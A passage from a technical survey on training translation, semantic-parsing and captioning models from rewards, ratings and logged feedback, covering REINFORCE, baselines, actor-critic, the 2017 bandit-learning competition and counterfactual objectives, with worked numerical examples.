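Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to use BLEU as a reward for neural networks because they thought supervised training made poor use of the reference translations they had. During this training, a network predicts each word from the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, and one mistake can lead to others. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They also pointed out that supervised training improves the prediction of single words, while developers judge whole translations by BLEU.

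Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook used REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The network wrote a whole translation and received the translation's BLEU score as its reward. They never got this to work in a reasonable time when they started from a random network. They explained that an untrained network is in effect choosing among about 10,000 words at each position, compared with about 50 for a trained one. Their solution, MIXER, began with ordinary supervised training. It then used the reward for only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended the rewarded part backwards in stages until it covered the whole sentence.

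On German–English subtitles of TED talks, MIXER reached a BLEU score of 20.73, compared with 17.74 for supervised training. The reward may not explain most of this gain, since a method that only mixed the network's own words into supervised training reached 20.12. MIXER's advantage was clearer in headline writing, where the other method did worse than plain supervised training. But the headline experiment also showed that training on one metric can lower another. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the network on ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference a summary covers, its ROUGE score rose from 13.01 to 16.22, but its BLEU score was 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the supervised network.

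Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, built on minimum error rate training. For each source sentence they drew up to 100 translations, scored them against the reference, and trained the model to lower the expected loss over this sample. BLEU rose by as much as 7.20 points for Chinese–English, and by about 1.5 points for English–French and English–German. Two people then compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the new system's translation in 54 percent of cases and the old system's in 22 percent, and the other preferred the new system's in 53 percent and the old system's in 25 percent. Two judges provide limited evidence, but the results suggest that a large gain in BLEU can bring a real improvement in translation.

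*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU for English–French but "barely improves the human impression of the translation quality". The gain was only 0.81 points after Google had combined eight networks, and raters saw only 500 examples, so they may have missed a slight improvement. The paper also suggests that BLEU may not match what raters perceive as quality. Researchers have nevertheless remained interested in using BLEU as a reward. *TensorBLEU* (2025) offers a faster way to compute it during training, and describes slow computation on ordinary processors as a major barrier to wider use.

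### The update for a neural network

These methods need a reference for every training sentence. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, the 2017 paper by Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, returned to the case in which the learner gets only one score. The loop is the same as in 2015, and the update is

new θ = θ + γ × R(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

θ is the network's weights, R(y) is the reward for the sampled translation, and p(y | x) is the probability of that translation given the source sentence *x*. The gradient, ∇ log p(y | x), gives the direction to move the weights to make the translation more probable. Since the translation's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, the same reward applies to every word, good or bad.

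The 2017 update is closely related to the 2015 one, because the gradient of the log-probability in a log-linear model is exactly φ(y) − average φ. They differ only in that the 2017 update moves towards a translation in proportion to its reward, while the 2015 update moves away from it in proportion to its loss. Both are right on average because the gradients average to zero over all the translations the system might draw. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the average update.

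Subtracting a number from the reward can make a large difference to a single update, so Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted the average of the rewards received so far, which reinforcement learning researchers call a baseline. Suppose a network has only three candidates, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It calculates these with a softmax, which exponentiates a raw score for each candidate and divides each result by their total. The network draws B, which earns a reward of 0.8. If the average reward is 0.5 and the step size is 1, the update multiplies the gradient by 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3.

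For a softmax, the gradient for the candidate drawn is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for each other candidate is the negative of its probability. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of the change in the candidate's raw score, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.989.

| Candidate | Old probability | Gradient | Change in raw score | Before dividing | New probability |
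|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.430 | 0.435 |
| B (drawn) | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.21 | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.188 | 0.190 |

In a real network, the raw scores depend on shared weights, so training cannot set each one independently. A change made for one sentence also affects others.

If B had earned only 0.2, the multiplier would have been −0.3 and B's probability would have fallen to 0.235. Without the baseline, the multiplier would have been 0.2 and the probability of this poor translation would have risen to 0.349. Such mistakes slow learning, although they eventually cancel out because the network also draws better translations and raises their probabilities by more.

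If A would have earned 0.4 and C 0.3, the expected reward is exactly 0.5, and the reduction in noise is easy to calculate. The next table shows how B's raw score would change after each possible draw.

| Candidate drawn | Chance | Change without baseline | Change with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.56 | +0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.09 | +0.06 |

The average change is 0.09 in both columns. Without the baseline, B's score falls in 70 percent of the draws and occasionally jumps. With the baseline, it rises every time, and the variance is about 15 times smaller.

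### Results on news and TED talks

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French–English network on parliamentary debates and adapted it separately to news commentary and TED talks. They simulated the reward with a variant of BLEU that Google had designed for single sentences. The results below are on BLEU's scale of 0 to 100 and come from a network that builds rare words from smaller pieces. The results for learning from scores are averages of two runs.

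| Training on the new texts | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| One score per sentence, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| One score per sentence, with baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| Full supervision | 33.31 | 36.23 |

With the baseline, the network gained 4.08 points on news commentary, two thirds of the gain from full supervision, and 5.89 points on TED talks, half of the gain from full supervision. The statistical systems of 2016 with many features had gained at most 0.82 points on news. On TED talks, even a network trained only on the 153,000 talk sentences and their references, without any parliamentary debates, scored 32.81, higher than the network that learned from scores.

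Learning from scores preserved more of the network's earlier ability than full supervision did. After adaptation to TED talks, the network's BLEU score on parliamentary debates fell from 31.81 to 29.84 with learning from scores and to 23.39 with full supervision. The smaller drop may be partly because the network had adapted less to the talks.

Pairwise learning was less successful than it had been in the statistical systems. It needed far fewer rounds, but gained at most 1.79 points on news and made no significant gain on the talks. One difficulty was finding a suitable second translation. When the researchers drew every word from reversed probabilities, the translation was neither fluent nor related to the source, so they reversed the probabilities for only one randomly chosen word.

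The best run on news commentary used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences. The system therefore processed each sentence about 19 times and could produce a new translation each time. A user who reads a text once would not score the same sentence repeatedly.

### A competition with one attempt per sentence

The competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised in 2017 removed this advantage. As Sokolov and colleagues describe, a server sent the systems about 1.3 million German product descriptions one at a time. Each system had to translate a description before it could see the next, and got one simulated score for its only attempt. The organisers added up all the scores, so any poor translation a system tried while exploring counted against it.

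| System | Learned from scores | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, neural with selected training texts | No | 248,333 |
| Heidelberg, neural without baseline | Yes | 237,663 |
| Statistical system | No | 229,622 |
| Best statistical learner | Yes | 225,535 |
| Heidelberg's neural starting system | No | 222,066 |
| Heidelberg, neural with baseline | Yes | 212,703 |
| Neural system trained on the hidden references | No | 780,580 |

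The best Heidelberg learner's total score was 7 percent higher than that of the system it started from. But with the baseline, which had helped on news and talks, the total fell below the starting system's, and all three statistical learners did worse than the statistical system that never learned. Maryland had the highest total among the competing systems. Its team had retrained its network on the public texts most similar to the product descriptions. The team also tried reinforcement learning. According to *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017), the translations first got worse because of exploration and then slowly improved.

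The scores were often misleading. The references came from editors who followed Amazon's rules for product pages and freely added, removed or rewrote words, so an accurate literal translation could get a low BLEU score. About half of the pairs were also reversed, so the German text was the edited translation and the original English was the reference. For "für starke, glänzende nägel" ("for strong, shiny nails"), the reference was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". This helps explain why the system trained on the references earned more than three times as much as any competitor, since it could learn the editors' habits directly.

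A team from the French laboratory LIMSI instead used the scores received so far to fit a linear model that predicted a translation's reward, and used the predictions to choose among new candidates. This was a simple reward model, although it learned from BLEU scores rather than human ratings. The published totals cover only completed runs and do not include LIMSI's system.

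## Testing with simulated raters

Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested whether a neural translation system could learn from ratings as coarse, inconsistent and biased as people's often are. A full study with users would have been expensive, so they trained the system on BLEU scores distorted to resemble human ratings.

### A second network that predicts the score

Subtracting the average of past rewards, as the Heidelberg researchers did, doesn't account for how hard each sentence is. If the average is 0.5, a mediocre translation of an easy sentence may score 0.6 and become more probable, while an excellent translation of a hard one may score 0.4 and become less probable. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the average with the reward predicted for each sentence. Their method, advantage actor-critic, came from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which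 Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained systems to play Atari games and explore 3D mazes.

The translation network is the actor. A second network, the critic, reads the source sentence and the words translated so far, and predicts the score that the finished translation will get. The update is

new θ = θ + γ × Σ (R(y) − V(words before *t*)) × ∇ log p(word *t* | x, words before *t*)

The sum runs over the positions *t* in the translation. R(y) is the score of the whole translation, and V is the critic's prediction of that score just before the network chose word *t*. The difference between them is the advantage. Training makes a word more probable if the translation scored better than the critic had predicted at that point, and less probable if it scored worse.

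In the thunderstorm example, the system gives a probability of 0.3 to the good translation, which scores 1.0, and 0.7 to the poor one, which scores 0.25. Both begin with "Heavy thunderstorm", so a perfect critic predicts the probability-weighted average score, 0.475, until the system chooses the third word. If that word is "about", the translation will be the poor one, and the prediction drops to 0.25.

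| Word | Critic's prediction before the word | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.475 | −0.225 |
| thunderstorm | 0.475 | −0.225 |
| about | 0.475 | −0.225 |
| the | 0.25 | 0 |
| main | 0.25 | 0 |
| city | 0.25 | 0 |

This system has no alternative to "Heavy thunderstorm", so in practice only the probability of "about" falls. If the system had drawn the good translation, "over" would have had an advantage of 0.525. The critic therefore eases the credit assignment problem by helping to locate the word where a translation went wrong, even though the rater scored only the whole sentence.

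The critic learns from the same scores as the actor. After each translation is scored, training moves all of the critic's predictions for that translation closer to the score. The extra network slows training. A batch of 64 sentences takes 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for supervised training.

Nguyen and colleagues had first tried an older critic design. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) trained a critic to predict a separate value for every word that could come next. That critic could read the reference translation, and after each word it received a reward equal to the change in the partial translation's BLEU score. A system that learns from ratings has no reference and gets only one score, at the end. Nguyen and colleagues could not get reasonable results with the older design under these conditions.

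The older design also tends to overestimate the value of words that the system has rarely tried, so Bahdanau and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulled the values of all possible words towards their average. A critic that predicts a single expected score is less vulnerable to this error, because improbable words contribute little to it.

### Three ways to distort a score

Nguyen and colleagues treated each sentence's smoothed BLEU score as the rating an ideal expert would give. They trained the system on a distorted version of this score and used the original to measure its progress.

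They imitated coarse rating scales by rounding *s* to the nearest of *g* + 1 evenly spaced levels. If *g* is 5, the possible ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

They added random noise to imitate disagreement between raters. They estimated how much noise to add from 7,200 sentences that several Mechanical Turk workers had each rated on a 100-point scale. They treated the workers' average rating of a sentence as its true quality and measured how much individual ratings differed from it. Workers agreed most about very bad and very good translations, while a translation with an average of 50 could easily get any rating from 20 to 80. The standard deviation was about 0.64 times the average for averages below 50, and it shrank as the average rose above 50.

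Raising each score *s* to a power ρ simulates harsh and generous raters. Scores between 0 and 1 fall when ρ is above 1 (harsh) and rise when it is below 1 (generous).

The formulas change a score of 0.3 as follows:

| Distortion | Score that the system receives |
|---|---|
| Rounding to six levels | 0.4 |
| Rounding to two levels | 0 |
| Noise at the human level | Random, but between 0.11 and 0.49 about two thirds of the time |
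| Very generous rater (ρ = 0.25) | 0.74 |
| Generous rater (ρ = 0.5) | 0.55 |
| Harsh rater (ρ = 2) | 0.09 |
| Very harsh rater (ρ = 4) | 0.008 |

None of these distortions makes a worse translation score higher than a better one on average, although rounding can produce ties. The simulation therefore leaves out readers who do not know the source language and consistently prefer fluent mistranslations to clumsy but accurate translations. More ratings from such readers would not correct their errors. The simulated noise is also drawn separately for each rating, so it tends to cancel out over many sentences. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the sentence.

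### Learning from undistorted scores

The experiments used transcripts of TED talks. Nguyen and colleagues first trained their networks with supervised learning on 186,000 German–English or 190,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs. Each network then made one pass through about 165,000 more examples, translating each sentence and receiving only a score. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same starting networks on these examples with reference translations.

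They measured the average BLEU of the translations the system sampled during this stage, and the BLEU of its translations of separate test talks. For the test talks, the system chose the most probable word at each position instead of sampling.

| Language pair and measure | Starting BLEU | Gain from scores | Gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, sampled sentences | 38.26 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
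| German–English, test talks | 24.94 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Chinese–English, sampled sentences | 32.79 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Chinese–English, test talks | 13.73 | 0.86 | 1.18 |

On the German test talks, learning from scores did better than learning from references, even though a score contains much less information. This result is less impressive than it looks because, as Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote, over 95 percent of the sentences in the scoring stage had already appeared in the supervised training. The networks had gone through the references for those sentences about ten times. The system learning from references therefore had few new ones to learn from, and the scores mostly helped the other system make better use of sentences it had already trained on.

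The test talks did not overlap with the training material, so the gains of 1.82 and 0.86 are evidence that the system translated new sentences better. The gains do not show that ratings could teach a system to handle a new kind of text, since the experiment used TED talks throughout.

Nguyen and colleagues also started from weak networks that had been trained on the supervised data for only one pass. Training on scores raised these networks' sampled-sentence BLEU by 7.07 points for German and 3.60 for Chinese, far more than training on references did. But on the test talks, scores added only 1.61 and 0.92 points, compared with 3.94 and 2.31 for references. One possible reason is that sampled translations improve whenever a network produces its most probable words more often, even if the same words remain the most probable.

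The result is discouraging for languages with few reference translations, whose systems would probably start out weak.

### Learning from distorted scores

Rounding the ratings did not measurably reduce the gain in sampled-sentence BLEU as long as the scale had at least six levels. With fewer levels, as on a five-star scale, the gain shrank steadily, but even ratings of only 0 or 1 improved BLEU by at least one point.

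Noise was the most damaging distortion. Noise with a fifth of the variance of human ratings had no effect, but noise with the full variance cut the gain by about 30 percent for both language pairs. That would leave a gain of roughly 2.0 points instead of 2.82 for German, and 0.75 instead of 1.08 for Chinese.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.3 for a translation whose true score is 0.4. The advantage should be 0.1, but at the human level of noise the score has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the advantage comes out negative about 35 percent of the time. When that happens, the update makes a better-than-expected translation less probable. The system still learns because it averages its updates over batches of 64 sentences and trains on thousands of batches.

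Harsh and generous scoring did less harm, and in most settings the system kept at least 90 percent of its gain. The critic probably helps, because it trains on the same skewed scores, so its predictions become equally harsh or generous. The exception was the harshest setting, ρ = 4, which cut the gain for Chinese by 35 percent. At that setting, the difference between translations worth 0.2 and 0.3 shrinks from 0.1 to less than 0.007, so the system gets almost no sign that one is better.

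Nguyen and colleagues conclude that under realistic noise the results "do not significantly degrade". The system still improved, but noise removed 30 percent of the gain in sampled-sentence BLEU, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also varied one distortion at a time, whereas the star ratings that eBay collected from its users could be coarse, noisy and skewed at once.

### The rules of the 2017 competition

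Amazon and Heidelberg University's 2017 competition tested learning from simulated ratings on text that was new to the systems. Entrants could check their software on a practice server with 48 sentences and tune their methods on another with 40,000 product descriptions, which they could translate several times. They then had a single pass through the 1.3 million descriptions on the main server.

WMT (2017) announced that the task's feedback would combine several quality measures, but the server returned only a smoothed BLEU score. It did not add artificial disagreement between raters, although the loose references already made many scores unreliable.

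Adding up all the scores favours systems that were good from the start, so Sokolov and colleagues also used two other measures. One was regret, which is how far a system's scores fell, on average, below those of a system trained on the hidden references. Regret decreases over time only if a system learns. For the other measure, the organisers inserted the same 4,000 descriptions at 12 points in the sequence and compared each system's translations.

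The organisers entered six learners of their own, and teams from Maryland and LIMSI also took part. Five of the organisers' learners have a direct counterpart that did not learn. Dividing their total scores by the number of descriptions gives these averages:

| Learner | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, no reward baseline | 0.183 | 0.171 |
| Neural, with reward baseline | 0.164 | 0.171 |
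| Statistical, expected loss with Adam | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, expected loss with Adadelta | 0.165 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, random changes to weights | 0.161 | 0.177 |

Adam and Adadelta are methods for adjusting the step size during training. The last system in the table added random noise to its weights before each translation and submitted the translation that then ranked highest. This avoided sampling improbable translations but did not improve the total.

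The one successful learner, the neural system without a reward baseline, followed a preset schedule that sharply reduced exploration after 700,000 descriptions. From then on, it multiplied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, by 0.99 after each description. After 300 more descriptions, the temperature would be about 5 percent of its original value, and the step size would have shrunk even faster. The system therefore spent nearly half of the competition using what it had learned, with almost no further exploration or learning.

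Results on the repeated test descriptions cast some doubt on how much this system had improved. Its average sentence score caught up with those of the systems that did not learn. But those systems stayed ahead throughout on BLEU computed over all 4,000 descriptions together, the usual way to evaluate a finished system. For some systems, this BLEU score fell while the average sentence score rose. Sokolov and colleagues point out that the learners had trained on sentence scores, which the researchers considered the right measure for this task. Still, the result suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the score used as the reward.

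### Why the outside teams struggled to learn

Maryland's winning entry did not learn from the scores. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* describes how the team chose its training texts. They collected German product descriptions from the servers and trained one language model, which predicts the next word from the preceding ones, on these and another on the public texts. They then kept the public sentences that the first model predicted best relative to the second.

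On the development server, training on the best 30 percent of the public sentences raised the average score from 18.70 to 20.16 on BLEU's scale of 0 to 100. On the main server, the team's entry chose at random among six versions of the system, whose individual averages ranged from 18.07 to 20.13. The best version alone would therefore have scored higher than the winning total.

The team tried reinforcement learning with advantage actor-critic. They first trained the critic on 320,000 scores that eight of their earlier systems had collected on the development server. Even so, sampling words instead of choosing the most probable ones initially lowered the score by about 3 points, and the system needed about 40,000 descriptions to recover. It recovered on the same development data that had supplied the critic's training scores, so the result may overstate how well the method would do on unfamiliar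 text. On the main server, a programming error sent some translations in the wrong order, which produced scores near zero and left the test incomplete.

LIMSI's approach had a built-in safeguard against bad learning. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, describes how it chose between the original statistical system and a version that selected translations by their predicted reward. For each description, the program used the system with the higher value of

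average score so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of descriptions so far and *n* is how many of them that system had translated. The second term gives a system that has had few chances another try. Suppose that after 10,000 descriptions the original system has translated 9,000 with an average of 0.17, and the adapted one has translated 1,000 with an average of 0.10. Their values are about 0.215 and 0.236, so the adapted system translates the next description despite its lower average.

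On the 40,000 development descriptions, this procedure chose the original system 91 percent of the time and averaged 0.163, compared with 0.174 for the original system alone. The safeguard limited the loss, but the adapted system never became good enough to make up for the lower scores from trying it.

Wisniewski suggests that the adapted system may have had too few features, and that its predictions may have been too inaccurate. The mean squared error was about 0.06, so a typical error was about 0.24, larger than the average score. The scores were also poor training data for the reward model. "Simply brilliant and totally cool!", a correct translation of "einfach genial und absolut cool!", scored less than 0.01 because the reference did not translate the German directly. A product code that the system had copied unchanged scored a perfect 1.

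To reduce this problem, Wisniewski trained the reward model without scores below 0.1 or perfect scores. The average rose to 0.165, still below the original system's.

Sokolov and colleagues wanted a future competition to let systems learn from stored feedback. Entrants would then no longer need a live server and could train on batches of examples instead of updating after each score.

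## Learning from stored feedback: map questions and image captions

A system that learns during use changes after every rating or small batch of ratings, so nobody can test each new version before users see it. To avoid this problem, a company can store each input, its system's output and the feedback on that output. It then trains a new system on this log and releases it only if it passes its tests. Researchers call this off-policy learning, because the feedback is on outputs from a different system than the one being trained. They also call it counterfactual learning, because it involves estimating how the new system would have done if it had been in use.

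Companies have several reasons to prefer learning from stored feedback. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) mention that updating a system during use adds delay, and that companies want to test updates before release. They also note that a system must show some users inferior translations if it explores. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021) add that some users give hostile or unrepresentative feedback. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

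### What a log leaves out

Because commercial systems avoid exploring, a log normally contains only the top-ranked output for each input and no feedback on any alternative.

If the old system had chosen its outputs at random, a standard correction would be inverse propensity scoring, which divides each reward by the probability that the old system chose that output. A translation with a probability of 0.1 appears in only a tenth of cases, so its reward counts ten times. On average, this gives the right estimate of how a new system would perform. But a system that always displays its top choice picks it with a probability of 1, so the division changes nothing, and the alternatives never appear because their probability is 0.

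Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, cite a 2008 proof that learning from logs is impossible unless the system that produced them explored enough. They still expected translation logs to contain some accidental exploration. For example, the German word *Stunden* can mean "hours" or "lessons", and a system may translate it differently depending on the rest of the sentence. Ratings of many sentences then provide some evidence about both word choices, even though each sentence has only one rated translation.

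### Why the obvious objective fails

Suppose a log contains two translations. The system translated the storm headline as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and received a reward of 0.9. It translated a candle's product description as "burning time: at least 40 lessons" and received 0.1. The obvious way to train a new system is to maximise the average of reward times probability:

objective = (0.9 × p(storm) + 0.1 × p(candle)) / 2

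The two translations belong to different inputs, so raising the probability of one need not lower the probability of the other. Raising p(candle) always raises the objective, because even a reward of 0.1 is positive. The objective is therefore highest when both probabilities are 1, even though a reader considered one of the translations terrible.

A system that learns during use is less prone to this error because it also samples other translations of the candle description, which are missing from a log. Their higher rewards lower the probability of the bad translation.

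Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler call the obvious objective deterministic propensity matching. Their reweighted version divides by the sum of the logged outputs' probabilities:

reweighted objective = (0.9 × p(storm) + 0.1 × p(candle)) / (p(storm) + p(candle))

| p(storm) | p(candle) | Obvious objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.37 |
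| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

Raising both probabilities from 0.5 to 1 no longer increases the reweighted objective, which rises only when the storm translation gains probability relative to the candle translation. In general, the derivative of the objective with respect to a logged output's probability is that output's reward minus the objective's current value, divided by the sum of the logged outputs' probabilities. Outputs with rewards above the objective's current value gain probability and the others lose it, much as they do with a reward baseline.

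The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness. The reweighted objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 even if the storm translation has a probability of only 0.01, provided that the candle translation has none. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved that, for a log of any size, the objective is at its maximum when at least one output with the highest reward in the log has some probability and every output with a lower reward has none. Maximising the objective would therefore remove all probability from an output with a reward of 0.85 if another output earned 0.9. Stopping training early can prevent this.

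However, early stopping does not control which outputs gain the lost probability. When "at least 40 lessons" becomes less probable, some other translation of the candle description must become more probable, and it could be even worse.

### Filling the gaps with a reward model

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler dealt with this by training a reward model on the log and using it to score translations that nobody had rated. In their "doubly controlled" objective, each logged translation *y* of a sentence *x* contributes

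(R(y) − c × R̂(y)) × relative probability of y + c × Σ R̂(y′) × p(y′ | x)

R is the logged reward and R̂ is the reward model's prediction. The relative probability is the translation's probability divided by the average for all logged translations. The sum covers up to 1,000 of the system's candidates *y′* for the sentence.

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.2 for "at least 40 lessons" and 0.7 for "at least 40 hours", and *c* is 1. The sum increases when probability moves from "lessons" to "hours", even though no reader has seen the "hours" translation. The term before the sum corrects the reward model's prediction where the log contains a real reward. Here the prediction for "lessons" was 0.1 too high, so the correction is negative.

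The number *c* sets how much the objective relies on the reward model. In the simpler variant it is 1. In the other, the researchers set it to the covariance of the real and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predicted rewards, which minimises the variance of the estimate.

They tested the objectives in simulation with statistical translation systems. They adapted one system from general German–English texts to TED talks, using a log of 122,000 sentences, and another from French–English parliamentary debates to news, using 30,000. For each sentence, the original system produced only its top-ranked translation, and a program stored that translation's BLEU score as the reward. The reward model was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of ten decision trees.

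| Training | TED talks, BLEU | News, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted objective | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With reward model, *c* = 1 | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| With reward model, calculated *c* | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Weights set with reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best variant achieved 72 percent of the improvement that references gave on the talks, and 40 percent on news. Calculating *c* made a significant difference only on the talks, where it averaged 1.35. On news it never exceeded 1.14, so the two variants were nearly the same.

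The reward model helped even though its individual predictions were poor, differing from the real score by an average of 15 BLEU points on the talks and 11 on news. The errors largely cancelled out, so its average prediction was within 0.7 points of the average score on both.

Lawrence and colleagues also created logs in which the old system chose translations at random. On the talks, the best gain from these logs was 2.09 points, compared with 2.02 from the log of top choices. They concluded that companies can safely log only top choices. The result supports this conclusion for adapting a system with 12 or 14 weights, using a log in which every sentence has an accurate score. A log from real users would not have accurate scores for every sentence.

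The same researchers tried to use logs to test a system before release. They used 10,000 translations that the old system had chosen at random, with their scores, to estimate the BLEU score of the system trained on references. Depending on the method, the estimates were wrong by 4 to 8 points on the talks and by 1 to 8 points on news. The old and new systems differed by less than 3 points, so most of the estimates would have been useless for deciding which one to release.

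### Map questions

People first supplied the logged feedback in this line of research for a system that answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a geographical database that volunteers maintain. The system uses a semantic parser, a neural network that translates an English question into a formal query. A program then runs the query on the database. For example, this query counts the railway stations in the west of Paris:

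`query(west(area(keyval('name','Paris')), nwr(keyval('railway','station'))), qtype(count))`

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, explain why such a system is hard to train in the usual way. Few people know the query language well enough to write correct queries. Asking people for correct answers is no easier, because they would have to count, for example, the 951 hotels in Paris that the database contains. For the same reason, ordinary users cannot judge the system's answers. If the parser searched for restaurants instead of hotels, a user would see only a wrong number, with no reason to doubt it.

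Lawrence and Riezler therefore asked people to judge the system's interpretation of the question. A program converts the query into a short form with up to eight kinds of statement: the town, a reference point, the type of place, the type of question, whether to search nearby, whether to return only the closest result, the distance and the compass direction. The user clicks "Yes" or "No" beside each statement to mark whether the question contains that information. Places have labels such as "tourism: hotel", and the user can point at a label to see a description from OpenStreetMap's wiki.

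For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the form correctly listed Heidelberg, towns and "How many" but gave the direction as south. For "artwork from the berlin bears", it listed the Hotel Bayerischer Hof as a reference point. Anyone who can read the question can spot these errors without seeing the query.

The parser began with supervised training on 2,000 pairs of questions and correct queries. It then produced queries for 1,000 new questions, and five of those queries were invalid. Nine recruited users checked the other 995 using forms, with only one person judging each query, as would happen in real use. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, or about four and a half hours in total, and finished 728 of the forms in under ten seconds each. They approved every statement for 531 queries.

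A single score for a whole query would have wasted much of this work, because a query with one wrong part would have earned the same zero as a query that was entirely wrong. Instead, a program traced each statement back to the words, or tokens, of the query that had produced it. Tokens behind a "Yes" received a reward of 1 and tokens behind a "No" received 0. The part-by-part objective adds up

reward of token × log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

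over all tokens. In the Heidelberg example, training makes the tokens for the town and the question type more probable. It ignores the token for "south" instead of making it less probable, as Lawrence and Riezler (2018) explain in a companion paper, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*. With rewards of only 0 and 1, this amounts to supervised training on the approved parts of each query.

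Reweighting is difficult with a neural network. The sum of probabilities should cover the entire log, but the network updates its weights after every 80 queries, and recalculating the sum each time would take too long. Lawrence and Riezler recalculated it about four times per pass through the log and reused the latest value in between. This weakens the correction, because a sum that stays fixed during an update can change only the size of the step and no longer pushes down the probability of poorly rated queries. They acknowledge that the shortcut loses part of its formal justification, but found it worked well enough in practice.

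They repeated the experiment with simulated feedback on 22,765 queries. A program produced this feedback by comparing each query token by token with the correct one. The table shows F1 scores on 2,000 test questions, averaged over three runs for the trained systems. F1 combines the share of all questions that the system answers correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that are correct.

| Training | Feedback from people (995 queries) | Simulated feedback (22,765 queries) |
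|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised training on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One score per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One score per query, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Part-by-part feedback | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Part-by-part feedback, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

Feedback from people improved the parser by 0.99 points. This was significantly better than the original parser and supervised training on the approved queries, but not significantly better than the other ways of using the feedback. The gain is small, but people spent only four and a half hours giving the feedback.

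The objective without reweighting also improved the parser, although it fails in the storm and candle example. One reason is that wrong queries had a reward of exactly 0, so training did not reinforce them. The bad translation in the example did harm because its reward was slightly above 0.

The simulated gain of 6.96 points suggests that more feedback would help a great deal. At 16.4 seconds per query, people would need about 104 hours to provide that much feedback. But the simulated feedback also came from correct queries and contained no misjudgements, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to quantity.

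After training on people's feedback, 90 percent of the newly correct answers came from corrected labels. The rest involved the type of question or the structure of the query. For example, given "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the original parser searched for land used for retail, but the parser trained on simulated or human feedback could learn to search for florists.

Lawrence's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP*, compared this approach with training the same parser on questions with known answers. Training on known answers worked better because the system could try many queries for a question and check each result. But known answers are expensive, and the form was meant to replace them.

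The nine users judged questions from a prepared collection, and a program had generated most of them from templates. Lawrence and Riezler planned to add the form to the live map service, where people would check the interpretation of their own questions. They expected users to have a reason to fill it in, since users could see from it whether the system had understood their question. If a user rejected a statement, the system could immediately offer its next-best query without that statement.

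### Image captions

Companies and laboratories often collect ratings to compare systems and then have no further use for them. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Seo, Sharma and colleagues (2020) used such ratings to train a system that writes image captions.

The training set contained about 130,000 captions written by several captioning systems. For each caption, ten people had answered the question "Is this a good caption for the image?" The reward was the share of "yes" answers, rounded to the nearest eighth. Each image had 4.5 captions on average, and the ratings often covered both good and bad captions for the same image, which is an important difference from a commercial log.

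The captioner first went through supervised training on 3.3 million images with captions from the web. An ordinary policy gradient method would then have sampled new captions from it, but nobody had rated those. Seo and colleagues drew captions from the rated collection instead and used the update

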